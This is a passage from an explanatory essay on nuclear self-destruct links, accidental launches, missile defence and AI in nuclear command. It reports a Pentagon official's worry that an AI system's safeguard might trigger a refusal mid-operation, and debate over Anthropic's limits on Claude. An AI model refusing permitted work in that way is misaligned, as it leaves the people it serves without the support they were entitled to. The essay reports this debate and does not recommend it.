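where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the receiver takes in. Sending a message faster takes more bandwidth, which lets in more noise. A destruct message can be short and slow. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes of 32 bits each, with every code sent six times, which makes 9,600 bits. He gave the satellite ten minutes to send them but kept it silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the 9,600 bits go out in 60 seconds, or 160 bits per second. That corresponds to a bandwidth of about 160 hertz. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the noise is

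1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 160 ≈ 6.62 × 10^-19 watts.

A signal ten times stronger than the noise is usually enough. Frankel assumed a ratio of 100 to allow for losses, so the missile's antenna must collect 6.62 × 10^-17 watts.

The satellite can save power by aiming its signal at the Earth. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a dish only 40 cm across produces a beam that just covers the Earth. Within that beam the signal is 158 times as strong as it would be if the satellite radiated equally in all directions, a factor called the antenna's *gain*. The missile's antenna has to receive from every direction, so it collects only the power that passes through an area of about 8 square centimetres (7.96 × 10^-4 square metres).

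By the time the signal reaches the missile, it has spread as if over a sphere with a radius of 42,000 km. The transmitter therefore needs

(6.62 × 10^-17 × 4π × (4.2 × 10^7)²) ÷ (158 × 7.96 × 10^-4) ≈ 11.7 watts.

An ordinary LED light bulb uses about the same amount of power. Frankel estimated that a satellite 2,000 km up would need only half a watt, a twenty-fifth of that amount. He concluded that most of the money would go on deploying the satellites and redesigning the re-entry vehicles.

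His calculation covers natural noise but not jamming. The target state would be best placed to jam the signal, but it would want the missile destroyed. The more likely jammer is someone who helped launch the missile and wants it to reach its target.

### Guessing, intercepting and splitting the code

The destruct code is a random number that matches one stored in the missile. A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. A computer could broadcast them all quickly, so the receiver must listen only briefly and accept few attempts. If it accepts 100, an enemy's chance of guessing the code is

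100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023,

or about 2 in 100 million.

That is the chance for a single missile. If 400 missiles each had a different code, the same 100 guesses would have about 1 chance in 107,000 of destroying any of them, and would almost certainly destroy no more than one. If all 400 shared a code, a correct guess would be much less likely but would destroy every missile in flight. The limit on attempts could also stop the owner from destroying a missile, because an accomplice of a rogue crew might use up all the attempts with wrong codes before the right one arrived.

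The owner would have to change the codes from time to time in case a spy had learned them. In Frankel's scheme, equipment at the missile generates a new code and sends it to the control centre under a *one-time pad*. This is a random key, as long as the message, that both ends already hold and use only once. His example uses six digits. The sender compares the code with the key and writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ:

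| | Digits |
| --- | --- |
| New destruct code | 011010 |
| Secret key | 110110 |
| Message sent over the open line | 010011 |

The control centre compares the message with its own copy of the key in the same way and gets 011010 back. An eavesdropper who sees only 010011 learns nothing, because every possible code would produce that message with some key. This protection is absolute only if the key is truly random and stays secret. Reusing the key would also weaken the protection, because an eavesdropper could compare the two messages and see where the two codes agree.

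The control centre still has to store the codes, and a spy might reach them there. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several centres so that none held all of it. Cutting a 32-bit code in half isn't safe enough, because a thief with one half has only 65,536 possibilities left to try, and 100 guesses would have about a 1 in 655 chance of success. Cryptographers have had better methods since 1979, which reveal nothing about the code until someone has enough of the pieces.

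Frankel also suggested dividing the code so that the owner could rebuild it even after losing some of the pieces. Suppose that five centres hold one piece each and any three pieces are enough. If a spy has a 10% chance of getting into each centre, the chance of getting into at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single centre holding the whole code. If an attack has a 10% chance of destroying each centre, the chance that the owner loses the code is also about 0.9%. Both figures assume that the centres fail independently, and they would be too low if all five ran the same faulty software.

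### The stop channel as an attack channel

General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would give an enemy's agents a way to "dud" the weapon. Allen and Levin take this account from the journalist Eric Schlosser. Permissive action links don't carry the same risk, because someone who steals an unlock code still needs physical access to the weapon. A stolen destruct code would work from far away by radio, when the owner most needed its missiles.

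McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel tried to give that assurance with a second code, the *disable code*, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct device. The device would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once a president had irrevocably decided to attack, the control centre would send the disable code, possibly before the launch order. After that, a stolen destruct code would be useless. Frankel wanted only people high in the chain of command to hold the disable codes, even if lower commanders had received authority to launch.

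The disable code answers much of Power's objection, but a president who uses it gives up any chance to reverse the attack. Missiles that don't receive the code remain open to sabotage. The code also becomes worth stealing, since a conspirator who had it could make a rogue launch unstoppable.

A government could limit the damage from stolen destruct codes by fitting the destruct link only to ICBMs. Allen and Levin estimate that about half of the active US arsenal is on submarines. An enemy with every ICBM destruct code would still face retaliation from the submarines, so stealing the codes would give it little reason to attack. ICBMs are also the missiles that a president feels the most pressure to launch early.

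Frankel's security argument, which dealt mainly with people guessing, intercepting or stealing codes, is weaker today because an attacker may not need the code. Guessing it is as hard as it was, and a longer code would make it harder, but tampered software in a receiver could accept the wrong number. A tampered chip could also generate "random" numbers that its maker can predict, which would defeat both the code and the one-time pad. Borja (2020) quotes a 2018 report by Congress's auditors, which said that testers had taken control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools and gone largely unnoticed. The report covered new weapon systems in general, so it doesn't prove that anyone could do this to a nuclear missile.

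An attacker could also mislead the people who hold the codes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works to reduce nuclear risks, warns that hackers could insert a false attack warning and make an innocent country look responsible. If missiles had a destruct link, forged evidence could also persuade a control centre that a legitimate launch was unauthorised, and the centre would then use genuine codes to destroy the missiles.

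Allen and Levin think that security has improved enough to justify a radio link for destroying a missile in flight. They propose a one-way channel with codes that the owner sets immediately before launch, so an enemy who had studied the design still wouldn't have the key. They concede that the scheme depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics, and they point to the protected factory at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that makes many of the components. In their method, the sender and the missile hold the same secret key. A digital signature would be safer in one respect, because the missile could check an order without containing the secret needed to create one.

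### Weight, cost and reliability

Frankel found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct links, mainly because these would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. They disliked coded locks even more. If forced to choose, they showed some preference for the link, which would not stop a captain from firing, though the missile might be destroyed in flight. Frankel hoped that the Navy might accept the link despite its resistance to locks, but he conceded that locks would be much cheaper.

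The destruct device might also go off by accident. If a receiver picked up random noise at 160 bits per second for ten minutes, and acted on any run of 32 bits that matched its code, the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 45,000. The designer can make this chance negligible by requiring the missile to receive the same code twice before acting. Mechanical faults are harder to rule out by calculation, so engineers would have to test the altered re-entry vehicles thoroughly.

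Frankel expected an explosive charge to add little weight to a missile but gave no figure for the whole package. Karas (2001), in the Sandia study *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, was more concerned about cost, because both countries would have to equip all their missiles and build a network to carry the order, and many Russian missiles were near the end of their service lives.

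### Whether the target would wait

Karas also doubted that the link would prevent a war. The target state might detect the missile's launch and fire its own missiles on warning before it saw the first one destroyed. Even if that state had destruct links too, confirmation that the first missile had been destroyed could easily come too late for it to stop its own. In return for the risk and expense, he wrote, commanders would gain "only a few minutes of decision time". Frankel's estimate was about 20 minutes. The estimates may differ because Karas described explosives that break up the missile, as on a test range, while Frankel's device would keep working on the re-entry vehicles after the engines had burned out.

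The time the target has depends heavily on where the missile came from. In the illustration below, the owner needs nine minutes to discover and destroy a missile launched by mistake, and the target needs five minutes to launch its own missiles before the incoming one lands.

| Event | ICBM, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
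| Owner establishes that nobody ordered it | minute 4 | minute 4 |
| Owner gives the destruct order | minute 8 | minute 8 |
| Re-entry vehicle is destroyed | minute 9 | minute 9 |
| Target's last chance to order a reply | minute 25 | minute 10 |
| Time for the target to confirm the destruction | 16 minutes | 1 minute |

A country targeted by an ICBM has time to see whether the missile has been destroyed before deciding to retaliate. A submarine-launched missile leaves less time, so a delay of another minute or two would make the destruct device useless for preventing retaliation, although it would still save the targeted city.

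Meanwhile, the launching country would use the hotline to explain that the missile was a mistake. The target country would have reason to doubt this, because a real attacker might say the same thing to delay retaliation. It would find the explanation easier to believe for one missile than for fifty. If even one re-entry vehicle failed to respond to the destruct code, the explanation could look like a trick.

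An accident in South Asia shows how little of Frankel's procedure a government may manage to follow in practice. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. According to Pakistan's military, the missile flew about 124 km into Pakistani territory and came down near the town of Mian Channu, some seven minutes after launch. Nobody died. India publicly admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. That August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

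Pakistan asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it hadn't worked. India's brief public statements did not answer the question. If the mechanism had worked, an officer at the base would have had only three or four minutes to use it before the missile crossed the border. If the prime minister had to make the decision, it would probably have taken longer than the whole flight. India could have warned Pakistan without any new equipment, and Pakistan complained that it had not.

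Pakistan did not retaliate, which counts against the idea that a target state will always fire back. But it had seen only one missile, which did not explode, and the two countries were not at war. A government that saw several ballistic missiles coming during a crisis would have much less reason to wait.

### Which launches it could stop

The arms-control analyst David Mosher sorted accidental and unauthorised launches into three types in a presentation to the National Academy of Sciences (Mosher, 2004, in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*). A rogue commander or terrorist may launch a missile without authority, a training accident or malfunction may launch one, or a government may launch on purpose because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

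The destruct link suits rogue launches and malfunctions best, because the leadership never wanted the launch and can act as soon as it finds out. After a launch on a false alarm, the link helps only if the people who gave the order realise and admit within minutes that they were wrong. It can't stop a deliberate launch that the president doesn't regret, because Frankel's rule requires destruct authority to sit with launch authority. Giving the destruct codes to somebody else would create a veto over the president, which would raise the same legal and practical problems as a veto before launch, with even less time to resolve them.

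### Launch on warning with a way back

Frankel thought the link would also strengthen deterrence. The threat to launch on warning protects missile silos only if an enemy believes it, and he suspected an enemy might not, since the president has so few minutes to decide whether an attack is real. With a destruct link, the president could launch some of the ICBMs and use their flight time to find out. The physicist Richard Garwin had discussed the same connection in a 1979 *International Security* article on using launch under attack to make up for the vulnerability of Minuteman silos.

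After a false report of an ICBM attack, there could be enough time to destroy the missiles launched in response. Suppose that the screens show warheads due in 30 minutes and the first American missiles leave at minute 25. When nothing explodes at minute 30, the president knows that the alarm was false, or at least badly wrong, and the American missiles still have about 25 minutes to fly.

During those first five minutes, though, Russia would have seen an American attack with no apparent cause and started its own launch-on-warning procedures. Destroying the missiles would also leave their silos empty, so the United States would lose part of its arsenal during a crisis. This may be why Frankel suggested launching only "some fraction" of the ICBMs.

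Deterrence may not need the extra credibility. President Reagan's 1981 nuclear directive treated launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive (2019). War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the option on the grounds that uncertainty deters a first strike. If an enemy already hesitates because the president might launch, making a launch more likely adds little deterrence and creates more chances for a mistake.

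The link may make a president more willing to launch, so it can reduce the danger from false alarms only if it is reliable enough to offset that. As an invented example, suppose a president would launch in 1 false alarm out of 100 without the link, but in 1 out of 10 with it, because a launch feels less final. If the abort fails, or comes too late to prevent retaliation, 1 time in 20, disaster follows 1 false alarm in 200, which halves the original risk. If it fails 1 time in 5, disaster follows 1 false alarm in 50, which doubles it. In this example, the abort has to succeed more than 90% of the time to reduce the risk.

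Frankel recognized that a leader might use the link to "play chicken", launching missiles as a threat and planning to destroy them later, but he argued that 40 years of nuclear history gave little reason to expect this. No leader in that period had a missile that could be stopped, so the history is not evidence of how leaders would behave with one.

Launching on a doubtful warning also conflicts with Frankel's protection against stolen codes, because the control centre couldn't send the code that disables the missiles' destruct devices while the president was still deciding whether to abort. If the attack was real, an enemy with the stolen codes could then destroy the retaliation in flight. There is a much stronger case for a destruct link as a safeguard against rogue launches and accidents than as a way to make launch on warning more believable.

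### From the Accidents Agreement to Sentinel

The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted the principle behind the link long before Frankel designed it. During their first talks on limiting strategic weapons, they set up a working group on nuclear accidents, and on 30 September 1971 they signed what became known as the Accidents Agreement. Article 2 of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each country to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

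Frankel found this remarkable, since neither he nor anyone he asked knew of an American device that could do it to a missile in flight. He searched Air Force and contractors' archives and spoke to former officials, including two defense secretaries and a head of the CIA, but found no official study. The agreement, which has no expiry date, does not clearly require such a device. A country can make every effort with the means it has, and Article 1 leaves each side to improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary".

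The idea gained its most influential supporter in February 1990, when Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to review their safeguards against accidental launch. As a first step, he wanted the Pentagon to overrule the armed services' objections to destroying or recalling missiles in flight. The Los Angeles Times article *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reports that the Air Force and Navy both repeated their warning that an enemy might use such a mechanism to neutralise a US strike. Nunn answered that a country trying to build a space-based missile shield could surely work out a secure link to its own missiles. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who advised on arms control, welcomed the review but thought it might be too early for destruct mechanisms, or at most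 time to explore whether they could be secure.

A federal committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, reviewed American safeguards and reported in 1992, within a few years of Frankel's fruitless search. One of its five study groups dealt with "Remote Destruct Options", according to a summary published by NTI (2026). NTI notes that the government has released the final report only in redacted form and that much of the review is still secret, so the group's conclusions are hard to learn.

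Nunn raised the idea again in May 2001, after leaving the Senate. Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that he presented it as a cheaper and more effective alternative to missile defence against accidental or unauthorised launches. Aviation Week's *CHEAP MISSILE DEFENSE* quotes him saying that test missiles already had such devices. Owners can destroy their own missiles far more easily than an opponent can hit them, but this advantage applies only to launches the owner wants to stop, and it depends on the owner's cooperation.

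NTI, which Nunn had co-founded, then paid for a study by the research institute RAND. Mosher and three colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, including a destruct-after-launch system. They planned a midcourse version for five to seven years later, after consultations and quicker steps such as moving American submarines away from Russia. At a seminar described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), Mosher said he found another of the ten particularly compelling, in which each country would place heat, noise and motion sensors around the other's silos, with several separate lines to send the readings back. A country that saw an attack on its screens could check whether any missile had left the other's silos. The sensors would help only against false alarms about land-based missiles, and hackers might tamper with the readings. But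 they would be useful before anyone launched, and they would give an enemy no way to destroy a missile.

No destruct link was in place when the plan's seven years ended. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) still listed its absence among the dangers of keeping missiles on alert. In September 2024, an article by Allen and Levin in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called for the Pentagon to build an abort link into Sentinel, the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III at an estimated cost of $140 billion. Depending on when the signal arrived, it would make the rocket destroy itself during boost, send it into outer space, or disarm the warhead. Sending it into space is the least plausible option, because an object needs about 11 km per second to escape the Earth and an ICBM reaches only about 7. Disarming the warhead is practical, but the target state could not see it happen,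 which is the difficulty Frankel raised.

The Pentagon has not announced a destruct link for Sentinel, the successor to the Minuteman III. Engineers could add a receiver more easily while designing a missile than after hundreds are in silos. The Minuteman III has been in service for more than 50 years, so a decision to leave the link out of Sentinel could last just as long.

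## Shooting down an incoming missile

A government can't rely on the owner of an incoming missile to destroy it, so it may try to intercept the missile itself. A 1999 US law called for defences against a limited attack, which people understood to include a few Russian or Chinese missiles launched by accident or without authority. A destruct link is meant for the same launches. Congress dropped the word "limited" in 2016. According to the American Physical Society, the United States has spent more than $400 billion on ballistic missile defence since 1957.

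The society's 2025 study examines only whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten fired in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It leaves out Russian and Chinese missiles because they are more numerous and harder to hit. It concludes that even against the North Korean missiles, US capabilities are low and will probably stay low.

### Boost phase: catching the rocket

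An interceptor is a rocket carrying a *kill vehicle*, a small craft that steers into its target and wrecks it by the force of the collision. Hitting a missile while its engines burn is attractive because the plume is easy to see and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys, but there is little time to do it.

Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect North Korea's Hwasong-15 with confidence, and another 20 to work out its path well enough to aim. To protect Alaska and both coasts, an interceptor has to reach the missile within about 260 seconds of the missile's launch, which leaves 195 seconds to fly. The Hwasong-18 burns faster, so an interceptor would have to reach it within 145 seconds of its launch to protect Boston, and could leave no earlier than 45 seconds after that launch. In the remaining 100 seconds, even an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km per second covers less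 than 500 km. It would also be chasing the missile from behind, because missiles bound for the United States fly inland over China. The American Physical Society found no safe base from which such an interceptor could protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched in northern North Korea.

Interceptors in orbit would get round the geography. But each one keeps moving while the Earth turns beneath it, so the owner needs a great many to be sure that one is always in range. If North Korea fired ten missiles together, the interceptors in range would be used up, and others would take about 200 seconds to move into place. The American Physical Society estimated how many the United States would need:

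| Attack | Interceptors fire almost automatically | 30 seconds allowed for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

With these numbers of interceptors, only one would be in range of each missile, and Alaska and some northern cities would be undefended. In the last row, giving someone half a minute to decide requires 20,000 more interceptors.

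That half-minute matters because a boost-phase defence could do serious harm by mistake. It might have to fire dozens of interceptors over Chinese territory, and the ones that missed would come down in China or Russia. Even a successful hit may stop the rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then fall short of its target and land in China, Russia or Canada. An attacker can make interception harder by launching decoy rockets alongside the real ones or by programming the upper stages to swerve.

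### Midcourse: finding the warhead

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to defend the continental United States against ICBMs, targets them in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. After the first warning, large radars track the missile and whatever it releases, and computers try to pick out the warhead. The interceptor's booster accelerates its kill vehicle, which is about 1.4 metres long, to roughly 7 km per second towards a predicted meeting point. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and can't resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

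The long coast may leave time for more than one attempt at interception, but any decoys travel alongside the warhead. An attacker can release metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to the sensors, or also put the warhead inside a balloon, so the defence has no bare warhead to look for. It can also break the last rocket stage into pieces or attack the radars. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and the large tracking radars couldn't follow objects in or behind it.

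The defence would fire four or five interceptors at every object it couldn't rule out as a warhead. At that rate, 44 interceptors cover eight to eleven objects, including decoys and debris. Firing once, checking the result and then firing again would save interceptors, but the United States has never tested the system that way, and the system may not be able to distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of rocket.

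In 20 intercept tests since 1999, the system has destroyed its target 11 times, though the testers knew roughly what was coming. Only two tests used targets that simulated ICBM-range warheads. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart.

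The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the American Physical Society's findings when the first edition of the study came out, Breaking Defense (2022) reported. The Pentagon's independent test office says the complete system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society acknowledges that the system may provide "some capability" against the simplest threats.

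### Terminal phase: the last minute

Air resistance separates lightweight decoys from the warhead only in about the last ten seconds before impact. An interceptor must already be close to the place it is defending to take advantage of this, so a terminal defence can protect a city or a base but not a country. The US Army's THAAD system, built to stop shorter-range missiles, covers about the area of a military base. Nobody has tested it against an ICBM warhead.

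Defences against shorter-range missiles have done much better in combat. In April 2024, Israeli and American defences stopped an estimated 60% to 80% of the roughly 60 Iranian ballistic missiles that flew on towards their targets in Israel. Iran had given advance warning of the attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes large spending on national missile defence, estimates that about 80% were stopped in a later round of fighting between the two countries. Those missiles travelled at around 3 km per second, less than half the speed of an ICBM warhead, and carried ordinary explosives, so a country could withstand one in five getting through. If a defence had an 80% chance of stopping each of ten nuclear warheads, it would have only about an 11% chance of stopping all ten.

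### Four shots at each warhead

Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds. Suppose that each interceptor succeeds half the time, which is close to the test record, and that the defence fires four at each warhead. The warhead gets through only if all four miss:

chance of stopping one warhead = 1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

chance of stopping all ten = 0.9375^10 ≈ 0.52

So a defence that stops a single warhead 94% of the time lets at least one of ten through almost half the time. Defending against all ten also uses 40 of the 44 interceptors. If each missile releases one convincing decoy, the defence has only about two interceptors for each of the 20 objects. The chance of stopping a given warhead then drops to 75%, and the chance of stopping all ten to about 6%.

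Multiplying the misses together like this is valid only if they have unrelated causes. Suppose instead that one time in five a shared cause makes all four interceptors miss, and that otherwise each hits with probability 0.625. Each interceptor still succeeds half the time overall (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), so single-shot tests would give the same record as before. But the chance of stopping one warhead falls:

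0.8 × (1 − 0.375^4) ≈ 0.78

If interceptors fail for a shared reason, the effect on an attack by ten warheads depends on that reason. The defence might pick the wrong object separately for each warhead, or every interceptor might have the same design flaw.

| Why interceptors miss | One warhead stopped | All ten stopped | All ten get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated faults | 94% | 52% | Almost never |
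| Wrong object chosen, separately for each warhead | 78% | 9% | Almost never |
| One flaw in every interceptor | 78% | 66% | 20% |

The design flaw gives a better chance of a perfect defence than unrelated faults do, because the misses are concentrated in the same attacks. But in one attack out of five, the defence stops nothing. With unrelated faults, the chance of that is less than one in a trillion, so a government that assumed the faults were unrelated would badly underestimate its risk.

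Some evidence suggests that interceptors share faults. Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the American Physical Society study, writes in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (2025) that the same malfunction occurred in three of the failed tests. The United States has tested firing more than one interceptor at the same target only once, using two interceptors.

### A film and a memo

Grego was writing about *A House of Dynamite*, a 2025 film by Kathryn Bigelow in which a single nuclear missile heads for Chicago. The United States fires two interceptors, and both fail. The film's defense secretary is furious that $50 billion has bought only about an even chance of stopping the missile.

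The Missile Defense Agency circulated an internal memo about the film on 16 October 2025 so that its leaders would not be "surprised" if the subject came up (The Japan Times, 2025). The agency accepted that the misses made good drama but wrote that results from real testing "tell a vastly different story" (The Washington Times, 2025). It also wrote that today's interceptors had shown "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade", according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*. The film's screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, stood by the coin toss, according to Slayton in Task & Purpose.

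Senator Ed Markey wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 30 October, contrasting the Defense Department's 100% figure with a 55% success rate, based on 11 successes in 20 tests. Markey (2025) accused the department of misleading the public and asked for the data behind its figure.

Both percentages can be right, because they cover different periods. Grego counts only three tests in the last decade. A system that works half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight, so three successes are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. It is reasonable to give recent tests more weight, since engineers fix faults and early tests used prototypes. But the interceptors now in their silos carry three different types of kill vehicle, each with its own success rate. Scoring the full record also requires judgement. In 2006 an interceptor struck its target a glancing blow, which the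 agency counts as a hit and the Pentagon's test office scores as "no kill".

Two misses are plausible. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, both miss one time in four. Grego points out that the film also makes interception easier by showing a missile with no visible decoys. However, the defence in the film fires only two interceptors, while the real system is meant to fire four or five at such a target.

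### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defence, called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, described a more modest start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A later stage, due by 2035, depends on technology that isn't ready, such as directed-energy weapons.

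Guetlein estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully carried out the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that the office was "not estimating what we're building". He may well be right, but the Pentagon had declined to brief the office on what it was building, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*. The estimates differ partly because the office priced the president's order rather than the Pentagon's plan.

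Twelve companies are competing for $3.2 billion in awards for space-based interceptors, and in August Guetlein announced that they had passed a first round of ground tests. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports plans for flight tests from 2027, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and purchases from 2030. The interceptors will therefore not be ready for the 2028 stage.

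The new ground-based interceptor, the Next Generation Interceptor, carries several kill vehicles. These would let the defence hit more objects, but they wouldn't help it tell which one is the warhead. The Pentagon originally wanted the interceptor in service from 2028, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Motor problems then delayed the programme by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Lockheed Martin, which makes the interceptor, now aims for 2030 (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

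Funding is the more immediate problem. The administration asked for about $17 billion for 2027 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority party pass a bill without the other party's votes. In August, Guetlein warned that without new funding "there is no Golden Dome" (*Guetlein*, Defense Daily, 2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee instead proposed $9.4 billion through the regular budget, about $8.1 billion less than the total request (*Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, MeriTalk). Congress has not passed that bill, and the government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December (*Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, says work is continuing with money already committed (Minadeo, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director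 argues*, 2026).

Russia and China can respond to the American missile shield even if it doesn't work yet, because they plan their forces decades ahead and have reason to assume that it might. Putin presented Burevestnik and Poseidon as ways round American missile defences.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and a hypothetical missile

Guetlein has called Golden Dome a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over how far a commercial AI system might take part in that automation. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wanted the company to allow every lawful use.

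During the negotiations, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Anthropic's rules would get in the way if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in Semafor, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei's answer was to check with Anthropic during the attack, and that Michael was outraged. In the Washington Post's report, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defense official characterised Amodei as replying that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out.

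Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

The two reports differ on when this happened and what the question was. Semafor put the exchange in early December 2025 and described hypersonic missiles, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre. The Post, writing in late February, placed it "last month", in January, and described a nuclear-armed ICBM, but treated it as the same meeting Semafor had reported. One outlet may have the details wrong, or officials may have combined several conversations into one, since Michael says the talks took three months. Neither article explains what Claude would have done to help shoot down a missile.

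The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reported that Michael described the talks on a podcast in March. In this version, the missile was Chinese and hypersonic, and the United States had 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered an exception for that case, and then another for swarms of drones. Michael complained that "exceptions doesn't work", because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was refusing to help with missile defence, though it doesn't settle what Amodei said in the meeting.

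Ninety seconds is too little time to call a supplier and negotiate, so whoever decides how the software may be used has to do so beforehand, as a president does when delegating launch authority before a war. Anthropic wanted a general limit with agreed exceptions, and argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to run weapons without people. A list of exceptions can fail in an emergency that nobody anticipated. Michael wanted a general permission, with the government alone judging what to do within the law. That would leave no outside check on a use that is lawful but beyond what the software can safely do. Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may set limits in advance.

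Michael also worried that a safeguard inside the software might trip during an operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him imagining that "some refusal happened" and left American forces at risk. General Power opposed a destruct link for much the same reason. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut the company off from defence work.

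The exchange was about interceptors, not the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Pentagon policy reserves for people. Michael argued that autonomy is low-risk here because an interceptor in space is "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". The argument is good for the midcourse phase, where a mistaken shot would mostly waste an interceptor. It is much weaker for the boost phase, where the interceptors might cross China and the system may have to fire before anyone knows for certain what has been launched.

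## AI in nuclear command and the human decision

Before a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, software may have detected an incoming missile in sensor data, estimated its target and drawn up possible responses.

Computers have done some of this work since the 1950s, following rules that engineers wrote. A machine learning model instead gets its behaviour from examples, so when it makes a mistake there may be no faulty line of code to find. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in January 2026 that developers have little data to train or test a model for nuclear command. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every attack in the training data would have to be simulated.

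### Where AI can enter the chain

Early warning is an obvious first use for AI, because satellites and radars collect more data than people can look through. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, named it in October 2026 as one of the fields that AI is entering. One public American project is Pathfinder, which General Glen VanHerck, then the head of NORAD, described in 2021. It used machine learning to find objects in radar data that older software had discarded. Pathfinder was meant mainly for air defence, and everyday air traffic provides far more examples for training than missile launches do.

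An error at this stage could make a nonexistent missile appear on the screens or hide a real one. It could also misplace the launch point, and the president might then plan retaliation against the wrong country.

Threat assessment is harder because the software has to estimate what somebody intends. In 2021 exercises, US commands tested software that watched for changes such as an unusual number of cars parked at a foreign base. VanHerck said it could give leaders days of warning. A wrong assessment would also come days before the predicted attack, and it would be hard to disprove because radar can't detect intentions.

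The Soviet Union tried something similar with the computers of its day. According to a 1990 report by a US presidential intelligence board, the KGB fed tens of thousands of items into a model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet leaders reportedly considered the country safe at 60% or more, and by 1984 the result had fallen to 45%. No war followed, but the model gave an exact-looking number to people who already feared a first strike, while Moscow was telling its agents abroad to look for signs of one.

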